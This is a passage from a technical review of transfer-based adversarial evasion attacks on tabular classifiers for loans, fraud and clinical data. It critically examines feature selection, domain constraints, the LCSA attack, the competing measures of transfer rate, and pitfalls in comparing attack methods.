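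In the Airbnb task, models predict the logarithm of a listing's price, and an attack succeeds if the prediction misses the true value by more than 0.75. If the logarithm is natural, the predicted price must be more than twice the true price or less than half of it. The low transfer on Airbnb could reflect this demanding threshold as much as the dataset's 133 categorical features.

Mathov and colleagues conclude that models trained on mixed data are as vulnerable as models trained on images. Their results support this for the neural source model. Against the tree-based targets, however, an attacker who had the training data and could change every mutable feature still failed on more than 60 percent of rows unless she also knew which features the target relied on.

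### A few dominant features

The gain from using the target's feature importances suggests that an attack transfers better when it changes the columns the target uses most. If a few columns dominate a task, separately trained models tend to rely on the same ones, and their gradients point in similar directions. Suppose two lenders' linear models, a source and a target, both give the loan amount a weight of 3. The source also gives existing debt a weight of 1, and the target gives the number of recent credit applications a weight of 1. The cosine between their gradients is 9/10, and with a budget of 0.3 a transferred attack lowers the target's score by 0.854, compared with 0.949 for a direct attack.

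This agreement holds only if the attacker can change the dominant feature. If the loan amount is immutable, her attack changes only existing debt, which the target doesn't use, so the transferred attack has no effect. A direct attack still lowers the score by 0.3.

Itzhakev and colleagues tested whether an attacker can find the dominant features without access to the target. Their source model is again a neural network with an embedding. In each round, the attack changes two features and a third that correlates with them, and stops once it fools the source. One version picks the two features at random. In the others, the attacker trains a tree model and ranks the features by its SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The targets are a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and another gradient-boosted ensemble.

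The experiments used three datasets. Hate describes 4,971 Twitter users, whom annotators had labelled as hateful or not. WIDS contains intensive care records. VideoTQ, owned by a telecoms company, describes video streams of high or low resolution. The last three columns give conditional transfer rates as ranges over the four target models. Each rate is the share of examples fooling the source model that also fooled the target.

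| Dataset | Mutable features | Fooled the source | Random choice | LightGBM importances | Random forest importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 109 of 115 | 99% | 3–14% | 21–46% | 72–87% |
| Intensive care | 45 of 74 | 87–89% | 9–25% | 18–41% | 36–55% |
| VideoTQ | 9 of 23 | 68% | 74% | 74–75% | 74% |

On the Hate dataset, choosing which features to change with the attacker's own random forest raised transfer from at most 14 percent to at least 72 percent. The source model was equally easy to fool with or without this selection. A neural source is evidently sensitive to many features that the trees hardly use, and changing those features fools only the source.

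The attacker can rank features with a different kind of model from the target. Against the LightGBM target on the Hate dataset, random forest importances gave a transfer rate of 85 percent, while LightGBM importances gave only 46 percent. Restricting the attack to features that matter to trees may also force larger changes before the source model misclassifies the example, which would add margin. Itzhakev and colleagues didn't separate this possible effect from the benefit of choosing better features.

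On VideoTQ, how the attacker chooses features makes no difference, probably because there are only nine to choose from. She fools the source less often than on the other datasets, but about three quarters of her successes transfer, even when she chooses at random. Freezing the loan amount had the same effect, weakening the attack on the source and bringing the transferred attack close to the direct one. On VideoTQ, the examples fooled both the source and the target on about 50 percent of all rows. HopSkipJump, an attack that queries the target tens of thousands of times per row, fooled the four targets on 50 to 68 percent. On Hate, HopSkipJump fooled the targets on every row, while examples with randomly chosen features fooled both models on 3 to 14 percent.

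VideoTQ also differs from the other datasets in its subject and its models' accuracy, so the comparison is only suggestive. Against the random forest, all five versions of the attack succeeded on exactly 500 of the 1,000 rows, and each class contributed 500 rows. The attack may have fooled the forest on every row of one class and none of the other, in which case the 74 percent reflects how easy one class was to attack more than the choice of features.

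Itzhakev and colleagues attacked only rows that both models had classified correctly, so the target's existing errors can't inflate their rates. But the attacker may have had more data than they intended, because they balanced the classes by duplicating rows of the rarer class before giving the source and the target separate halves of the training data. On the Hate dataset, each hateful user would then appear about eight times, so a random split would put copies of almost all of them in both halves.

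### Rules that tie columns together

A rule that links two columns can create transfer that would not otherwise occur. In the invented loan file, lowering the loan by $1,000 also lowers the monthly instalment by $33.21. On the scaled features, each one-unit change in the amount changes the instalment by 0.886 units. Suppose the source model has a weight of 1 on the amount and 0 on the instalment, and the L2 budget is again 0.3. Without the rule, the attack lowers only the amount, by 0.3. With the rule, the same budget must cover both changes, so the amount falls by 0.225 and the instalment by 0.199.

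| Target's weights (amount, instalment) | Fall in target's score without the rule | Fall in target's score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.199 |
| 1, −1 | 0.3 | 0.026 |

The first target uses only the instalment, so the attack has no effect on it until the rule carries the change over to that column. The second target treats a high instalment as favourable, so the same rule cancels most of the attack's effect. The rule's effect on transfer depends on whether both models respond to the linked columns in the same way.

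The instalment follows an exact formula, but many relationships between features in a table are only approximate. In the intensive care data, some features belong to clinical severity scores, and the table lacks some of the information doctors used to compute them. For four of these features, Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models that predict the feature from the rest of the row. Whenever the attack changes a row, the prediction replaces the feature's old value.

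To measure how coherent the finished examples were, they then trained an anomaly detector on the ordinary rows of each class and checked each example with the detector for the class that the target had predicted. If the lender's model now approves a defaulter, the test is whether her altered row looks odd among those of borrowers who repaid. Mathov and colleagues' definition instead requires the altered row to be plausible for a defaulter, so an example could pass one test and fail the other.

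On the intensive care data, an isolation forest, which flags rows that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 50 to 65 percent of the examples whose features were chosen at random and under 30 percent of those whose features were chosen by importance. So the examples that transferred more often were also more coherent. This doesn't show that coherence causes transfer, because Itzhakev and colleagues scored only examples that had already fooled both models and did not run the attack without the regression models.

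The Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack, or LCSA, builds the links between columns into the search itself. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, first learn a directed graph of the table in which small neural networks predict each feature from its "parents". They train ten such models on random subsamples and average them. If fⱼ is the average prediction for feature j, the attack changes that feature by

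δⱼ = νⱼ + fⱼ(altered parents) − fⱼ(original parents).

Here νⱼ is the attack's direct change to the feature, and the rest is a "ripple" from the changes to its parents. Unlike Itzhakev and colleagues' regression correction, the ripple preserves what is unusual about a row. If a patient's blood pressure is 130, and the model predicts 120 before the attack and 115 after it, the regression correction would record 115, while the ripple would lower the original value by 5, to 125.

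The ripple also changes the gradient for each feature, which now includes that feature's effect on every feature further down the graph. For the target that uses only the instalment, the direct gradient with respect to the loan amount is zero, but LCSA can still find that lowering the amount works. A second constraint, the structural budget, limits how much less likely the altered row may be than the original under the learned models.

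The abstract of *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* claims "superior structural consistency and transferability". Zhou and colleagues measured transfer as the target's robust accuracy, an unconditional measure, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They counted invalid examples as correctly classified. The table gives some of their results for LCSA and the two stages of CAA; lower figures mean better transfer.

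| Source and target | Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet to XGBoost | URL | 97.4 | 51.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| TabNet to LightGBM | URL | 98.2 | 64.5 | 49.6 | 35.1 |
| TabNet to TabTransformer | URL | 93.6 | 38.6 | 65.2 | 25.4 |
| STG to TabNet | LCLD | 67.4 | 29.3 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| TabTransformer to STG | LCLD | 66.4 | 61.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |

LCSA has the lowest figure in each of these rows. On the CTU network traffic, by contrast, no method lowered any target's accuracy by more than half a point.

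There are reasons to doubt that the ripple explains this lead. An example counts as valid only if it meets the structural budget, which comes from LCSA's own learned models, and the other attacks did not try to meet it. LCSA also fooled its source more often. On URL, it lowered the accuracy of its source, TabNet, by 87 points and that of TabTransformer by 68, a ratio of 0.79. CAPGD lowered them by 73 and 55 points, a ratio of 0.75, so most of LCSA's advantage for this pair comes from its stronger attack on the source. Against XGBoost, LCSA's ratio is clearly better, at 0.75 compared with 0.63 for CAPGD.

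The direct and transferred results are also hard to reconcile. On LCLD, LCSA lowered STG's accuracy by only 20 points, but the examples made on STG lowered TabNet's by 49. This would be impossible if Zhou and colleagues had tested TabNet only on the examples that fooled STG, so they must have either included failed examples or counted the two results differently. The same problem appears with MOEVA, which lowered its source model's accuracy by 26 points and XGBoost's by 60.

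Zhou and colleagues suggest that a coordinated change in several columns is better at crossing a tree's joint conditions, such as a low amount together with a low instalment. The idea is plausible, but they tested switching off the ripple only on direct attacks, not transferred ones. The results for boosted trees come from one source model on one dataset, and the transfer tables don't show how much the results vary across repeated runs.

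### How much do the rules themselves protect?

Attacks that ignore a dataset's rules often fail because their examples break those rules. Zhou and colleagues checked the output of each attack against each dataset's written rules before any repair. With an L2 budget of 0.5, projected gradient descent broke at least one rule in 32 percent of its examples on URL, 59 percent on LCLD and 72 percent on CTU.

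Learned dependencies do not replace these written rules. LCSA broke at least one rule in 4 percent of its examples on URL, 23 percent on LCLD and 52 percent on CTU. A statistical model can learn that instalments rise with loan amounts and still miss the exact figure by a few cents, which is enough to break an equation. Zhou and colleagues define validity by the learned budget, so it is unclear whether they counted examples that broke a written rule as successes in their accuracy figures.

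The protection shrinks once the attacker knows the rules, as Simonetto and colleagues' attacks on LCLD showed. *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) describes an algorithm that can be added to existing attacks and applies the largest change the rules permit. The paper reports that the algorithm guarantees valid examples and adds little computing time, but the abstract gives no transfer rates.

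Keeping the rules secret may not help for long, because an attacker can look for them in her own data. Zhou and colleagues list *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) among the works that extract constraints from data automatically instead of relying on an expert. They criticise such methods for recovering only a small set of high-confidence rules and missing much of the wider structure. Even a partial set would help someone attack an LCLD model if it included the instalment formula.

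Rules may seem to protect a model even from an informed attacker only because the attack is too weak. On CTU, the VIME network kept 94.9 percent accuracy under CAPGD and 87.6 percent under MOEVA, but only 14.5 percent under LCSA, although LCSA's examples may have broken the rules. TabTransformer and STG stayed at 95.3 percent under every attack.

Mathov and colleagues mention the simple defence of training a model only on immutable features, which the attacker cannot change. Changes to any other feature then have no effect on the model's output, so neither a direct nor a transferred attack can work. A lender that did this would have to judge applicants without their stated income or the size of the loan. Mathov and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy the model would lose.

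## What should a transfer rate count?

Many of the transfer figures so far are hard to compare because they measure different things. The 87 percent transfer rate that Itzhakev and colleagues report is a share of the examples that had already fooled the source model. Djilani and colleagues instead report the target's remaining recall over all the rows they attacked. Converting one figure into the other requires more data, and the choice between them can affect which attack or source model looks best.

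### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a researcher attacks n rows. The finished examples fool the source model on S rows, the target model on T rows, and both on J rows. A direct attack on the target fools it on D rows. Before any attack, the target's accuracy on the n rows is a.

| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional transfer rate | J / S | how far the target shares the source's weaknesses |
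| Joint success rate | J / n | how often one example fools both models |
| Unconditional transfer rate | T / n | the prospects of an attacker who submits every row |
| Robust accuracy | 1 − T / n | what the defender has left |
| Drop from clean accuracy | a − (1 − T / n) | the errors that the attack added |
| Success relative to a direct attack | T / D | what the attacker loses by not having the target |

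The joint rate is the conditional rate multiplied by S / n, the attack's success rate on the source model. An attacker who seldom fools the source model therefore gains little from a high conditional rate. The unconditional rate can exceed the joint rate because the target sometimes misclassifies a row that the source still classifies correctly.

Papers name these measures differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses "transfer rate" for the conditional measure and "error rate" for the unconditional one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses "transfer attack success rate" for the unconditional measure. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports both measures. All three are image studies, but the formulas are the same for tabular data.

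### A case in which the ranking reverses

For example, two attacks might use the same source model on 750 rows that both the source and the target classify correctly. If the target errs only on rows where the source was fooled, then J = T.

| | Source fooled | Target fooled | Conditional rate | Unconditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 300 | 240 | 80% | 32% |
| Attack B | 700 | 420 | 60% | 56% |

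A has the higher conditional rate, but B has the higher unconditional rate. An attacker who submits all 750 rows does better with B, which gets 420 of them past the target.

She might instead submit only the rows that fool her own model. Kurakin and colleagues link the conditional rate to this kind of attacker. Filtering this way would give her 240 successes and 60 failures with A, or 420 successes and 280 failures with B. If each failure costs her c times what a success earns, A is better only when c is above 180/220, or about 0.82. A fraudster who loses a stolen card at every failed attempt may well prefer A. A borrower who can apply only once has a 56 percent chance with B before she starts, but 60 percent is the better estimate once her altered row has fooled her own model.

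The conditional rate is the natural choice for asking how similar two models are, because it leaves out the rows on which the attack never got past the source. But A and B have different denominators, and the 400 extra rows that B covers may be harder ones. The counts could break down like this:

| Rows | A fools the target | B fools the target |
|---|---|---|
| 300 on which both attacks fool the source | 240 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
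| 400 on which only B fools the source | – | 150 (37.5%) |

Here B transfers better on the rows where both attacks fooled the source, and its overall conditional rate is lower only because it also fooled the source on harder rows. Comparing two attacks by their conditional rates is fair only on the rows they share. This problem doesn't arise when a researcher tries one set of examples on several targets, since the denominator then stays the same.

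Kurakin and colleagues published both measures for the same attacks on photographs. The figures below are for two copies of one image network, trained from different random starting weights. Each attack altered 1,000 images by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

| Attack | Source's error rate | Conditional rate | Unconditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 65% | 56% | 52% |
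| The same method in many small steps | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

They concluded that single-step attacks are best against a model the attacker can't see. The conditional rates support this, with a 10-point gap between the first two attacks. For an attacker who doesn't filter, the gap between these two networks is one point.

### The same comparison on loans

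In Djilani and colleagues' results for the LCLD loans, STG looks like a very poor source, at least partly because the attack hardly worked on STG itself. TabPFN detects 59.6 percent of defaulters without an attack, 52.1 percent when attacked with STG's examples, and 19.9 percent with RLN's. The next table divides the fall in TabPFN's recall by the fall in the source's own recall.

| Source | Fall in source's recall (points) | Fall in TabPFN's recall (points) | Ratio |
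|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | 64.3 | 49.7 | 0.77 |
| TabTransformer | 64.6 | 47.9 | 0.74 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 39.7 | 0.58 |
| TabICL | 49.5 | 33.6 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 57.6 | 30.8 | 0.53 |
| TabNet | 67.2 | 29.5 | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 37.1 | 25.0 | 0.67 |
| STG | 13.4 | 7.5 | 0.56 |

By this ratio, STG is about as good a source as RLN and better than TabNet. The random forest moves from seventh place to fourth. STG's low score as a source therefore comes mostly from the attack's failure on STG, although nobody knows whether examples from a stronger attack would transfer at the same ratio.

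The ratio divides one total by another, so it is not a true conditional rate, which requires each row's outcome on both models. The published totals still bound the conditional rate if we assume that CAA returned a row unchanged whenever it failed on the source, and that TabPFN did not begin to detect any defaulter it had originally missed. The 7.5 points that TabPFN lost must then come from the 13.4 percent of rows on which the attack succeeded against STG. The conditional rate on rows that both models first got right is therefore between 0.56, if TabPFN had originally detected all of that 13.4 percent, and 1, if it had detected only the rows it went on to lose.

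The attack succeeded on all of the 68.1 percent of rows that RLN had detected. TabPFN had detected at most 59.6 percent of defaulters, so the transfer rate from RLN is between 0.67 (39.7/59.6) and 1. This range overlaps with the one for STG, so the totals don't show whether STG or RLN has more in common with TabPFN. Recording both models' predictions for each row, before and after the attack, would answer that question.

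### Rows that the target already got wrong

TabPFN misses 47.9 percent of defaulters when given STG's adversarial examples, and 40.4 percent with no attack. An unconditional rate counts every miss, so it would put the attack's success at 48 percent, including borrowers whom the lender's model would have approved anyway.

The same thing inflates the unconditional success rate of the third attack in Kurakin and colleagues' results, which is 32 percent, compared with a conditional rate of 13 percent. The networks misclassified about 22 percent of the photographs before anyone altered them. If those stay misclassified and 13 percent of the rest become misclassified, the total is 32 percent, so about two thirds of the apparent success is ordinary error.

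The simplest correction is to subtract the clean error. Djilani and colleagues make this possible by including an "identity attack", which submits the original rows unchanged. The result is a net figure, because any wrong predictions that an attack corrects cancel some of its successes.

Researchers can also leave out the rows that a model gets wrong before the attack. Itzhakev and colleagues did this separately for each pair of models, which keeps as many rows as possible, but different targets are then tested on different rows. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* instead uses a common clean-correct subset, which contains only the inputs that every system under comparison handles correctly before the attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose 5,000 photographs in the same way in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, but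 they report the targets' accuracy instead of a success rate, because a fair success rate would require any model added later to classify all the original photographs correctly too.

A common subset also works for tables, but it excludes more rows where models are weak. On the URL data, the nine models' clean misses add up to 45.8 percent, so at least 54 percent of the phishing addresses would remain even if no two models missed the same one. On LCLD, no more than 59.6 percent of defaulters could remain, and the true share could be far smaller. The remaining rows are also the easy ones to classify. A result on them leaves out many borderline defaulters, who need only a small change to win approval, so the result for all rows is worth giving as well.

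Clean errors also make it hard to say which of two targets an attack hurts more. On the WIDS intensive care data, examples made on TabICL had these effects on two tree ensembles:

| | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with no attack | 49.3% | 80.4% |
| Recall on TabICL's examples | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Fall in points | 21.6 | 23.7 |
| Fall as a share of clean recall | 44% | 29% |
| Growth in missed deaths | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
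| Fall as a share of the direct attack's fall | 56% | 53% |

XGBoost loses slightly more points of recall, and its misses more than double. The random forest loses a much larger share of the deaths it used to predict, and its drop in points is smaller partly because it had less recall to lose. The drop in points is the better measure for a hospital that wants to know how many more patients its model would miss. The relative fall is better for judging how easily the examples overturn a correct prediction, since it approximates the success rate on rows that the target first got right.

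The last row of the table uses falls in recall instead of raw errors. Dividing raw errors (T / D) would give 81 percent for the forest and 67 percent for XGBoost. Clean errors would count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids this by computing its normalised rate on the clean-correct subset. The ratio of the two falls can exceed 1 when the direct attack is weak. For VIME's examples against the random forest on LCLD, it is 1.57.

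### Rows that break a rule

Suppose that 250 of attack B's 750 altered rows break a domain constraint, and that 210 of those 250 fool the target. Counting those 210 as successes leaves the unconditional rate at 56 percent. Counting them as failures gives 210/750, or 28 percent. Dropping all 250 invalid rows gives 210/500, or 42 percent. The 28 percent is the attacker's real success rate if the lender checks every file before scoring it. The 42 percent describes only the valid rows.

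Zeng and colleagues count a "flip" whenever the model's prediction changes, and a "feasible flip" when the altered row also satisfies all the rules. Their filtered success rate is the share of flips that are feasible. Like the conditional transfer rate, it can be high even when an attack rarely works. On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online card payments, an attack that repaired categories but could change any feature had a filtered success rate of 47 percent and averaged 93.7 feasible flips. When the researchers also froze the immutable features, the rate rose to 100 percent, but the average number of feasible flips fell to 4.3.

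Filtering after the attack can also make a vulnerable model look safe. On LCLD, a gradient attack that ignored the rules left an average of 3.7 feasible flips after filtering. When each step enforced the instalment formula and kept the immutable features fixed, the same attack with the same budget produced an average of 2,832.3.

Scores after filtering also need careful interpretation. Zeng and colleagues' main score is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model ranks the critical class above the other class. On LCLD it was 0.308 without an attack, 0.105 under the attack that ignored the rules, and 0.306 after filtering. They describe filtering as removing the invalid rows, but on IEEE-CIS every altered row was invalid, and the score after filtering was 0.433, the same as without an attack. They presumably put the original rows back, since a score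 can't be computed from an empty set. They warn that scores before and after filtering are not comparable.

### Attacks on one class

Many tabular experiments attack only the critical class. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação et al., 2021), for example, counts a success only when a model accepts a risky application. Robust accuracy is then recall on that class. No adversarial example can transfer to a model that rejects every application, so its robust accuracy is 100 percent. A model that approves every application scores zero, although no attack can change its predictions either.

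Djilani and colleagues report recall ranging from zero to nearly 100 percent for an adversarially trained TabNet, depending on the dataset. On LCLD it detects no defaulters, with or without an attack. On URL its clean recall is 99.5 percent, and its recall under a direct attack is 91.8 percent, the highest of any model in their comparison of defences. On WIDS its clean recall is 98.4 percent, compared with 79.7 percent after ordinary training. High recall may mean that the defence worked, or that the model now flags almost every case. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, would help distinguish the two. A model that predicted death for every WIDS patient would have a precision of only about 9 percent.

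For the foundation models, the researchers do report precision and the Matthews correlation. One of their defences replaces part of TabICL's context with adversarial rows. On WIDS, it raised recall under attack from 30.5 to 54.7 percent. Clean precision fell from 32.2 to 29.4 percent, and the Matthews correlation fell from 42.0 to 39.4. TabICL therefore gives somewhat more false alarms with the defence, but clean recall rose by less than one point, so a general tendency to predict death is unlikely to explain most of the gain in recall under attack.

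### Where the threshold lies

Recall also depends on the probability at which the lender starts to reject. Suppose that an attack lowers the target's estimated risk for five defaulters as follows:

| Defaulter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the lender rejects anyone scoring above 0.5, it detects three of the five before the attack and one afterwards, so the attack succeeds on two of the three detected rows. If the lender uses the same model on the same altered rows but rejects anyone scoring above 0.2, it detects all five before the attack and four afterwards, so the attack succeeds on one of the five.

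Thresholds matter most for rare classes, because a fraud model that flags only transactions with a predicted probability of at least 0.5 may miss most fraud. Cartella and colleagues therefore built a tuned decision threshold into their attacks. An attack designed to push the predicted risk just below 0.5 would stop too early against a lender who rejects at 0.2. Researchers comparing several targets can set each threshold so that every model has the same false-positive rate on clean data, as Demontis and colleagues did for malware at 0.5 percent.

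Cartella and colleagues' three attacks succeeded on every row of a small German credit dataset when they could query the model. The researchers also tried transferred examples on a production fraud detection system, which accepted 13.6 percent of them. Tests on working systems are rare in this literature, but the 13.6 percent shows the attack's effect only when compared with the share of unaltered frauds that the system accepts at the same threshold.

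PR-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold because it covers all of them. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive rows (here, defaulters), which is 0.20 on LCLD, so the attacked score of 0.105 is worse than guessing. It is also about as low as the score can go, since a model that ranked every defaulter as safer than every other borrower would still score about 0.11. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the attack that ignored the rules and the two that obeyed some or all of them all reached 0.105, although their feasible flips ranged from 3.7 to 2,832.3. PR-AUC also doesn't count the defaulters who would get a loan, so it can't replace a success rate at the lender's actual threshold.

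### A random change as a control

The target's error rate on unaltered rows doesn't show how many errors random changes of the same size would cause. If random changes fool the target nearly as often as transferred examples do, the two models need not share any weakness. Szegedy and colleagues included this comparison in the first transfer experiments on digits. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that image researchers often allow changes of 16 out of 255 brightness levels, which may damage a picture enough to confuse many unrelated models. Its main test allows only 4. It also uses targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class and so seldom succeed through damage alone. Targeting doesn't help with loans, where there are only two classes, so any error produces the class the attacker wants.

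A random control matters even more when the attacker can change only a few columns. In the earlier example of two linear lenders, the transferred attack lowered the target's score by 0.537, enough to win approval for an applicant with a score of 0.5. A random change of the same length would also work if its direction were within about 42 degrees of the best one. With two features, about 23 percent of directions are that close. With a hundred features, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to the best one, so practically none would succeed.

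Random changes can also fool tree ensembles when the trees' split thresholds lie very close to the original feature values, as they did in the random forests trained on digits. Without a control, a researcher might mistake such errors for evidence that the forest shares the source model's weaknesses.

For a table, the control should follow the same rules as the attack. One way to build it is to change the same columns of each original row by the same amounts as the attack did, but choose at random whether each number goes up or down. Categories need a random replacement, and linked columns need recalculating. These steps can alter the size of the change, so the researcher has to check the budget again. If attack B fools the target on 420 of the 750 rows and the random changes fool it on 90, the excess is 330 rows, or 44 percent of the total.

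The control can also help sort the rows. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses non-adversarial changes to separate fragile images from hard ones, and reports transfer for each group. For loan data, this would give one transfer rate for defaulters who would be approved after almost any change and another for those who need a change in the right direction. The second rate is better evidence that the source and target models share a weakness.

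## How can a comparison of attack methods mislead?

A researcher may run two attacks on the same loans and source model, test the results on the same target, and count successes the same way. One attack can still succeed more often because it made larger changes, ran for longer or had more information, even if it is no better at finding weaknesses that the source and target models share.

### Where an attack stops

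DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) look for the smallest change that fools the source model. DeepFool treats the model as linear, moves the row to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. For a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, the move is

d = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

C&W minimises

‖x′ − x‖ + c · z(x′),

where c is a weight and z is a penalty that remains until the source misclassifies the row by a chosen margin, κ. When κ is zero, nothing pushes the row past the boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead raises the loss as far as it can within its budget, so it usually carries the row well past the boundary.

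The earlier income thresholds show the effect, now with logistic regressions instead of trees. The applicant's scaled income is 0.48, the source model's threshold is 0.50, and the target model's threshold is 0.55.

| Attack | Size of change | Changed income | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 0 | just over 0.02 | just over 0.50 | approve | reject |
| DeepFool, overshooting by 2% | 0.0204 | 0.5004 | approve | reject |
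| PGD, budget 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.58 | approve | approve |
| DeepFool, change stretched to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.58 | approve | approve |

With one feature, all the attacks move in the same direction, so none of them searches better than the others. PGD's advantage comes entirely from its stopping rule.

PGD loses this advantage if the researcher's code stops it as soon as the source is fooled. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, tracked success on the source and the target during an attack. Success on the source reached 100 percent almost immediately, while success on the target was still low, and success on the target kept rising after that. Stopping at the first success on the source would have lost most of the transfer.

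### Comparing attacks at the same size

The simplest remedy is to make every attack produce changes of the same size. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020) did this in one of its image experiments by stopping each attack when its change reached a fixed L2 length. A single length can favour one attack by chance, so it is better to plot transfer rate against measured size over a range of sizes.

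The two linear lenders from the earlier examples show what such a plot adds. The source has weights of 2 and 1. The applicant scores 0.5 on the source and 0.55 on the target, and a score below zero again means approval. DeepFool overshoots by 2 percent, and PGD has an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The table covers two possible targets, one with the source's weights reversed and one with the same weights but a stricter cut-off.

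| Target's weights | Attack | L2 size of change | Target's score after attack | L2 size needed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | DeepFool | 0.228 | 0.142 | 0.307 |
| 1, 2 | PGD | 0.424 | −0.35 | 0.259 |
| 2, 1 | DeepFool | 0.228 | 0.040 | 0.246 |
| 2, 1 | PGD | 0.424 | −0.35 | 0.259 |

PGD fools both targets and DeepFool fools neither, so comparing only whether the attacks succeed would rank PGD first on both. Against the second target, however, DeepFool finds the better direction. A change of 0.246 in that direction is enough to fool the target, while PGD's direction requires 0.259. DeepFool fails there only because it stops at 0.228.

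To compare attacks over many rows, the researcher applies each one at a series of sizes and plots the share of all attacked rows that fool the target. PGD can run again with each budget, but DeepFool and C&W have no budget to set, so the researcher can scale up their changes or, for C&W, raise κ. Scaling gives the best change of the new size for a linear model but only approximates it for a nonlinear one, because the best direction may change with size. On tabular data, the researcher should repair each row before measuring how much it changed, because recalculating an instalment or rounding a number of accounts alters that amount. The norm also has to be the same for every attack. DeepFool and C&W usually minimise the L2 norm while PGD often limits the L-infinity norm, so an ε of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing for all three.

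Plotting a range of perturbation sizes also helps when every attack succeeds. Suya and colleagues found that nearly all attacks on ordinary image models reached 100 percent success when the perturbation budget was large enough, so they could not be ranked. When the budget was halved, some fell below 60 percent.

### Success and size on tables

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured the success of five attacks on tabular data and the size of the changes they made. It covered 11 datasets and four models: a logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers. The attacks were DeepFool, C&W, PGD, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. Every attack ran directly on the model it was meant to fool, so the results show how much the attacks change a row but can't be used to rank them by transfer.

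DeepFool overshot the decision boundary by only 2 percent, and C&W used a confidence margin κ of zero, so both stopped close to it. On Adult, a table of census records, the average L2 change was between 0.00 and 0.13 for C&W and between 0.30 and 0.41 for DeepFool, depending on the model. The other three attacks typically moved rows by 0.64 to 1.96, and PGD moved them by 4.42 on the plain network. On a table of electricity market records, the changes that fooled the logistic regression averaged 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.17 for C&W, compared with about 0.89 for the other three. In a test of these examples on a second model, PGD would have the advantage of much larger changes.

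The sign method, BIM and PGD also succeeded more often than DeepFool and C&W on most datasets. On the electricity data, nearly every attack worked at a large enough budget. C&W was erratic and sometimes barely beat random noise. He et al. gave it 10 optimisation steps in each of 10 rounds, and a longer search might have done better.

Average perturbation sizes can mislead when they include failed attacks. On phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, C&W's average change against the logistic regression was zero, which He and colleagues treat as a sign of how well it finds minimal changes. They also report that it altered none of the features there. An attack can't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one without changing the row, so C&W had probably failed and returned the rows untouched. The study's formula would still give C&W a success rate of about 29 percent, because the formula counts every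 misclassified row as a success and the model is only 71 percent accurate before any attack. Researchers should average the size over successful examples only and report the number of failures separately.

PGD's largest average L2 change, 4.42 on Adult, is also puzzling because it exceeds what the stated budget allows. He and colleagues list a standard budget of 0.3 per feature for their size comparison. Adult has 105 columns after encoding, so the L2 change could be at most 0.3 × √105, or about 3.07. The run must have used a larger budget, or the distance must be on another scale. This is a good reason to measure each change instead of relying on the stated budget.

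Some of PGD's changes may also do nothing to help fool the model. Against the neural networks, PGD altered about half of the one-hot columns, while BIM altered almost none. He and colleagues attribute this to PGD's projection step, but its random start is a simpler explanation. The random start adds noise to every column, which raises about half of the zeros and pushes the rest below zero, where clipping resets them to zero. An altered applicant could then have small positive values in both the "married" and "divorced" columns.

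### Equal steps are not equal effort

Image researchers usually compare attacks after the same number of steps, although a step may take far longer in one attack than in another. Suya and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 100 photographs, using four source models at once. Each attack had to produce one particular wrong class. They first gave every attack 100 steps, then 30 minutes per batch of five images.

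The two tests ranked a pair of attacks in opposite orders. At equal steps, SMI-FGSM, which combines gradients from different regions of an image, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines a running average of past gradients with random resizing of the image. At equal time, MIDI-FGSM did better because it was nearly twice as fast and so took about twice as many steps. With only 100 photographs, a small gap in success could be noise, but the difference in speed is too large to explain that way.

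A comparison can also mislead if it runs either attack for too few steps. MIDI-FGSM succeeded on fewer than 20 percent of images after 40 steps, a common choice for this kind of test. With more steps, it reached nearly 80 percent in less time than a slower attack, Admix-FGSM, took to run 40. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend running each attack until its success levels off, and comparing attacks by running time when time is limited.

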